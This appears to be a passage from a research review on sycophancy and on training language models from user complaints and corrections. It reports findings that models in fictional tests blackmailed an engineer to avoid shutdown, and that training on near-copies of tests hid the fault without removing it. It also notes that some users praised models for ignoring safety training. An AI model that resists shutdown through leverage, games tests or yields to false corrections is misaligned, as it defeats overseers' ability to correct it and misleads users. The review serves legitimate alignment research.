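A model could learn to pass sycophancy tests without becoming less sycophantic elsewhere. The best evidence on that risk comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied a different fault called "agentic misalignment". A model shows this fault when it does something plainly wrong in a fictional dilemma, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

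Researchers at Anthropic first generated about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced a temptation like the one in the test and didn't give in, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Claude Sonnet 4. This reduced the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. The researchers then added instructions while generating the transcripts so that the assistant explained its values and reasoning more often, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant acted equally well in both sets of transcripts, but training on those generated with the best instructions reduced the rate to about 3%.

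A larger set of this kind, with about 85 million tokens, brought the rate to about 1%. A different set of 3 million tokens, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, also brought it to about 1%. In separate automated audits, the model trained on advice did best, while training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues call training on near-copies risky because it removes the warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

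In the last step of making the advice data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. Nearly all of the benefit depended on these corrections, which were made by a model with a written standard to follow.

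It's unclear how much of this applies to sycophancy, because the paper reports no separate results for it. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. Giving way to a user on a Nobel Prize date might be a narrow fault, but sycophancy as a whole probably isn't, because models' rankings vary so much between tests of it. Narrow training can still have broader effects, since training on Wei and colleagues' synthetic examples based on movie reviews also reduced sycophancy in arithmetic. But the improvement on matters of opinion was much smaller, and the study didn't measure flattery or bad personal advice.

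Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give another reason to include principles. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. A corrected conversation in which the model sticks to 1903 is similarly ambiguous, because it could teach the model to follow the evidence or merely to trust its own answers. The corrected reply is less ambiguous if it explains that the 1903 physics prize came first and that a source showing otherwise would change the answer.

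### Measuring overcorrection

A model can overcorrect by rejecting valid corrections, as the resist-only version of Llama-3.1-70B did, or by becoming negative and contrary when nobody has asked for agreement.

Measuring the first form requires both valid and false objections, in proportions that resemble real use. Let $k$ be the share of right answers a model keeps when someone wrongly objects, and $a$ the share of valid corrections it accepts. If $v$ is again the share of objections that are valid, the model is right after an objection with probability

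$$v\,a + (1-v)\,k.$$

With the figures for Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only training beats no training if fewer than about 41% of objections are valid, and does worse otherwise. For Mistral-7B, balanced training beats no training unless more than about 81% are valid. As models improve, they leave fewer errors to object to, so the valid share $v$ probably falls and stubbornness does less harm on average, but it still does a lot of harm when an expert has spotted a real mistake. A single overall score can hide that harm, so developers should report $a$ and $k$ separately.

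Anthropic tracks the second form as "wet blanket" responses, meaning dismissive or discouraging ones. Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave these responses slightly more often. Such an increase would be expected if training against flattery also reduced some deserved encouragement.

Users may also object to a less flattering model. After feedback that GPT-5 felt too formal, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier", adding touches such as "Good question", and said it found no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. The announcement appears in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. OpenAI had good reason to test for this, since Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training models for warmth made them less accurate and more sycophantic. OpenAI's change was much lighter than theirs, which may be why it measured no rise, although the developer who started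 the thread was already complaining about unwanted "Great question!" openings.

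## Can user feedback be turned into reliable corrections?

Training a model to handle objections requires correct answers, which users seldom write. The public rated few of BlenderBot 3's messages, and Shi and colleagues note that written corrections are often sparse in public use too. But many users do use their next message to say what was wrong. In a survey for *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they correct mistakes or refine requests in a follow-up message. The percentages suggest that only 17 people took part.

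In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled user feedback by hand in 34 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Of the 179 follow-up messages they counted, 165 contained feedback, which they defined broadly enough to include rephrasing a request or asking for more detail. They also used GPT-4o-mini to detect feedback automatically. In conversations they had labelled in full, it found only 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback.

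### How JUICER rewrites bad replies

Shi and colleagues tested JUICER, their method for turning complaints into corrections, on the FITS dataset. To imitate public use, they hid the ratings and corrections for 80% of the replies but kept every complaint. This left 7,768 rated replies and 1,376 corrections. The method has four steps:

1. Train two helper models on the labels that remain. A satisfaction classifier reads the conversation, a reply and the person's next message, and predicts whether the reply was good. A reply corrector reads a bad reply and the complaint about it, and learns to write the correction.
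2. Use the classifier to label the other replies as good or bad.
3. Have the corrector write 60 candidates for each bad reply, and keep the one the classifier scores highest. Drop complaints that seem too vague to act on, such as "You are talking nonsense!" The test is whether the chatbot's next reply resembled the complaint, and about 62% of cases passed.
4. Retrain the chatbot on the good replies and the new corrections.

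A further version also used the bad replies as examples of what to avoid, through DIRECTOR. Crowdworkers then talked to each chatbot:

| Training data | Good replies | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 3.09 |
| The remaining human corrections | 39.4% | 2.89 |
| JUICER | 41.9% | 3.06 |
| JUICER, with bad replies as well | 45.5% | 3.34 |

The generated corrections were clearly of some use, but only the last version was rated higher than the original chatbot. The number of human corrections seems to have mattered little. Training on 1,376 of them gave 39.4% good replies, compared with 40.3% for all 6,601.

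Another variant of DIRECTOR reached 47.8% by not penalizing words that a bad reply shared with its correction. In the example about Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize, this variant would penalize "1911" but not "Marie".

The classifier is the weak point. Its balanced accuracy (guessing scores 50%) was about 95% on FITS but 59.7% on 923 replies from the public BlenderBot 3. Members of the public often ignore a bad reply or change the subject, but FITS workers had to write a complaint after every one, so the classifier could do well on FITS just by recognizing complaints. Without the worker's next message, its accuracy on FITS was only about 75%.

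The classifier also has to choose among the 60 candidates, and nobody has replied to those, so it lacks the message that made it accurate. It approved at least one candidate for 16,893 of 16,989 bad replies, which sounds better than it is. Suppose that all 60 candidates are bad and that the classifier wrongly approves each with a probability of 5%. If its mistakes are independent, at least one candidate passes with probability

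$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95.$$

None of JUICER's filters tests whether a correction is true, though some corrections were. When a chatbot said that the English had fought the French in the Wars of the Roses, the worker replied only that the search results differed. The corrector had access to the relevant search results and correctly named the houses of York and Lancaster. In a public conversation, a user complained that the chatbot hadn't explained how to make the best pizza, and one of the generated corrections ended with the mistaken claim that "the best sauce is fresh basil".

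### Rewriting with a stronger model

A stronger model might write better corrections. Suppose someone asks for a chart and then complains that the y-axis has no label. A developer could have the stronger model add the label, then train on the original request and the new chart.

Liu and colleagues tested this using 20,000 conversations for each training set. For requests that had led to a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new answer from the request alone and another that took the complaint into account. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of answers with SFT. The requests and the rewriting model were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the complaint's content. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

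| Conversations and model | MT-Bench, without and with the complaint | WildBench, without and with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, Vicuna | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, Mistral | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. One explanation Liu and colleagues suggest is that when users complain, they often ask for something they didn't mention in the request. During training, the model is given only the request, so it learns to guess what else users want. Guessing can help with a short, vague question, but WildBench requests usually state explicitly what the user wants, and a model that adds to them follows instructions less closely.

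Knowing which requests had led to complaints didn't help much either. When GPT-4o-mini answered from the request alone, training on those requests gave WildBench scores no higher than training on random ones. WildBench measures general quality, and the experiment had no separate measure of factual accuracy.

Liu and colleagues concentrated on complaints partly because praise looked unreliable. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request. In Chatbot Arena, many of these users were praising the model to encourage it to ignore its safety training. Training on praised and criticized answers with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings, lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with one set of conversations and to 24.3 with the other. Mistral,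 which started far lower, improved a lot with the WildChat data but hardly at all with the Chatbot Arena data.

### Fixes that AI judges miss

Liu and colleagues also compared the two kinds of rewritten answer, using a reward model as the judge. Rewrites based on the complaint won only 19% of comparisons when the judge was given just the request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that judges like this are the problem.

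The researchers first had a model plant errors in answers to 500 difficult prompts. It swapped a cause with its effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. It also wrote short complaints like those a user might type. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised each answer with and without a complaint. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

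| Problems fixed | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

Even vague complaints helped correct the planted errors. Complaints raised the small model's correction rate by about 32 percentage points when they gave the solution, 17 points when they only described the problem, and 10 points when they merely said the answer was wrong. But all the complaints were justified, because the researchers had planted the errors. The experiment doesn't show how the models would have responded to false ones.

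The results from real conversations need more caution. An AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, not whether the revised answer was true. Its verdicts agreed well with a human check on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). The real complaints had also been filtered by a model, which judged that only 47.9% of them should apply to every user who asks the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan is stating a preference, and a model that learned from this complaint would give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

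Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For real conversations, it chose the fixed answer in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Some of these answers may not actually have been fixed, given the low agreement with the human check. The planted errors are firmer evidence, and for those Gemini chose correctly in 54.6% of the large model's cases and 80.8% of the small model's.

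The judge could detect errors when they were almost the only difference between two answers. It preferred an original answer to the same answer with a planted error at least 96.6% of the time. But revisions made without a complaint tended to improve the style, and the judge seems to have favored them for that and missed the error. Judges also did worse on errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error unaided and 72.2% if it had needed the complaint.

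When the large model revised real answers, the AI judge preferred the unfixed answer 62.8% of the time. If the fixes were genuine and a developer used these judgments to build preference pairs, most of the pairs would train the model to repeat the problem the user had pointed out. It is safer to ask the judge about the particular error, for example whether the answer still says 1911, than to ask which answer is better.

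Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but they didn't train any models. A high rate of successful fixes therefore doesn't contradict the poor WildBench scores, because a model can use a complaint well when it is in the prompt and still generalize wrongly after training on it.

### Learning from the reply itself

Self-distillation skips the rewritten answer altogether. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does this with the comparison of token probabilities from the first section. The teacher is the model with the user's reply $o$ in its prompt, under a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer. The student is the same model without the reply. For an answer $y$ to a request $x$, training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's by minimizing

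$$\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x, o, y_{<i})\big],$$

where $\bar\theta$ means that the teacher stays fixed during each update. When a user asked for a formal rewrite of an email, the teacher gave much lower probabilities to "Hey", "Quick" and "Just". When the user's next message was an unrelated sum, the probabilities barely moved, so the model learned almost nothing from it. This is a useful property, because it removes the need for a separate classifier to decide which messages are feedback.

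The researchers trained four small models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of random conversations.

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general quality | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
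| IFEval, following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, mathematics and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Learning from unchecked replies produced small but fairly consistent gains in how well the models did what people asked, but had little effect on how much they got right. For the other three models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by no more than 0.3 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, Qwen3-8B scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% afterward.

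*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* does not test whether the trained models give way to false claims. One simulated user in its personalization experiments dislikes "sycophancy", but this covers only filler such as "Good question", and the researchers told the judge to ignore factual correctness. The model adapted quickly to the simulated user's tastes. After about 200 exchanges, the judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed one user's tastes, the model soon reversed its behaviour too.

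A proof in the paper's appendix gives a reason to worry about users who like agreement. Under assumptions that the researchers call idealized, the average training signal for an answer is

$$r(x,y) - \log Z(x,y),$$

where $r$ is how much the user values the answer and $Z$ is a normalizing term. To the extent that the proof applies to real models, this is approval training without the thumbs-up. The researchers themselves warn that the method can't tell well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

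The danger depends on how much a false correction changes the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the true date is 1903, a model gives it a probability of 0.8, and the user replies, "No, it was 1911." If the reply lowers the teacher's probability for 1903 to 0.3, the training signal for the true date is $\log(0.3/0.8) = -0.98$. If the teacher's probability falls only to 0.78, the signal is −0.03. False corrections would therefore affect a sycophantic model the most.

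Two other studies suggest that the teacher's judgement is weakest in this situation. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's disagreement from the answer the user proposes, and found that on short factual questions, models are persuaded almost entirely by the proposed answer. Challenges that offered no new answer made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that such a challenge can lead a model to correct itself if the model can reason before answering, but the teacher in self-distillation doesn't reason first because it only rescores an existing answer.

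*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a later method that deals with the vegan pasta problem. The model splits each user message into parts and sorts them. A part is a "Fix" if every valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, as with a factual correction. It is a "Spec" if it favours some valid answers over others, such as a request for a cooking analogy, and "Null" if it gives nothing to learn. Only Fixes change the model's default behaviour, through self-distillation, while a separate component learns when a Spec might apply. Because the model sorts the parts without an outside source, it could still label a plausible but false correction a Fix.

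### Feedback that follows the answer step by step

The teacher's advice also depends on the form of the feedback. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared three kinds of feedback on hard mathematics problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 problems and tested it 12 times on each of 30 other problems.

| Feedback during training | Share of attempts right | Problems where the most common answer was right |
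|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 19.7% | 8 of 30 |
| A full reference solution | 30.6% | 13 of 30 |
| A critique of the model's own steps | 35.8% | 17 of 30 |

In the second and third rows, the teacher received the feedback and the model learned by self-distillation. The first row used ordinary reinforcement learning, so its low scores may partly reflect the training method. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to choose the best of several checkpoints, and the figures come from those.

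A larger model, given the reference solution, wrote the critique. It copied the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there. A full reference solution is equally correct but reaches the answer differently, so a teacher using it lowered the probability of correct steps merely because the solution worded them differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found a similar effect in preference training, where light revisions worked much better than answers written from scratch.

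The critic's wording also mattered. If the critic wrote that a step was correct without copying it, the teacher drifted away from that step. If the critic quoted a wrong step before correcting it, the teacher tended to copy the error. Ordinary complaints often quote the error, as in "1911 was her second one", so they may be poor feedback for this method even when they are true. Kara and Ersoy based these observations on example problems and didn't try short complaints about facts.

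The experiment varies the form of the feedback, while a reference solution keeps its content mostly correct. It measures accuracy only in mathematics and does not test sycophancy. No users took part, so it shows only how useful a well-made correction can be when the right answer is already known.

### Users find the problem and someone else checks the fix

Users are good at pointing out problems that a model would otherwise miss, but their messages don't establish the right answer. The model can usually carry out a fix once it has been told what to change, but neither it nor an AI judge reliably notices whether the fix is correct. These results suggest that a complaint should prompt a check against a source, a calculation or an expert's knowledge, and that training should use the result.

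The importance of checking grows as models improve. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $h$ the share of wrong answers that users complain about, and $f$ the share of right answers that they complain about. The share of complaints that are justified is

$$\frac{e\,h}{e\,h + (1-e)\,f}.$$

Suppose users complain about 30% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones (both figures are invented). If 10% of answers are wrong, about 63% of complaints are justified. Checking answers that drew complaints would find about six times as many errors as checking the same number of answers at random, but training on every complaint would push the model away from a right answer more than a third of the time. If only 2% of answers are wrong, checking complaints still finds errors much more often than checking at random, but only 23% of complaints are justified.

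Developers can also use complaints to choose test questions. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and found that it made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor. Scoring such a test also requires knowing the correct answers.

Users can't report errors they don't notice, so a model that learns only from their reactions can end up training on its own failures. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small models worked on simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts that a separate model judged successful from the user's reaction. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they didn't know whether the agent had done what it promised. The separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the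 attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

Learning from reactions worked better in a shopping test, where the simulated users knew the outcome. An early version of the reaction reader mistook polite resignation for success, and three of its five training runs collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judges its own work, apparently because so few attempts passed the stricter check. Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failures in their training data tended to have worse final results (a rank correlation of −0.81).

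Checks therefore have to include some answers that users didn't complain about, especially where users can't see the outcome. Random samples or critic models like those of McAleese and colleagues would work.

The results on step-by-step critiques are another reason to store a confirmed correction as a light edit of the original answer. A complaint that turns out to be a matter of taste belongs in that user's settings.

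Complaints that fail the check are also worth keeping. If a user insists on 1911 when the model's answer of 1903 was correct, the complaint is a realistic false objection, and pairing it with a verified reply that politely keeps to 1903 makes a good training example. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had to generate such objections with other models. A company that checks its users' complaints would collect both false and justified objections, in roughly the proportions that occur in real use.
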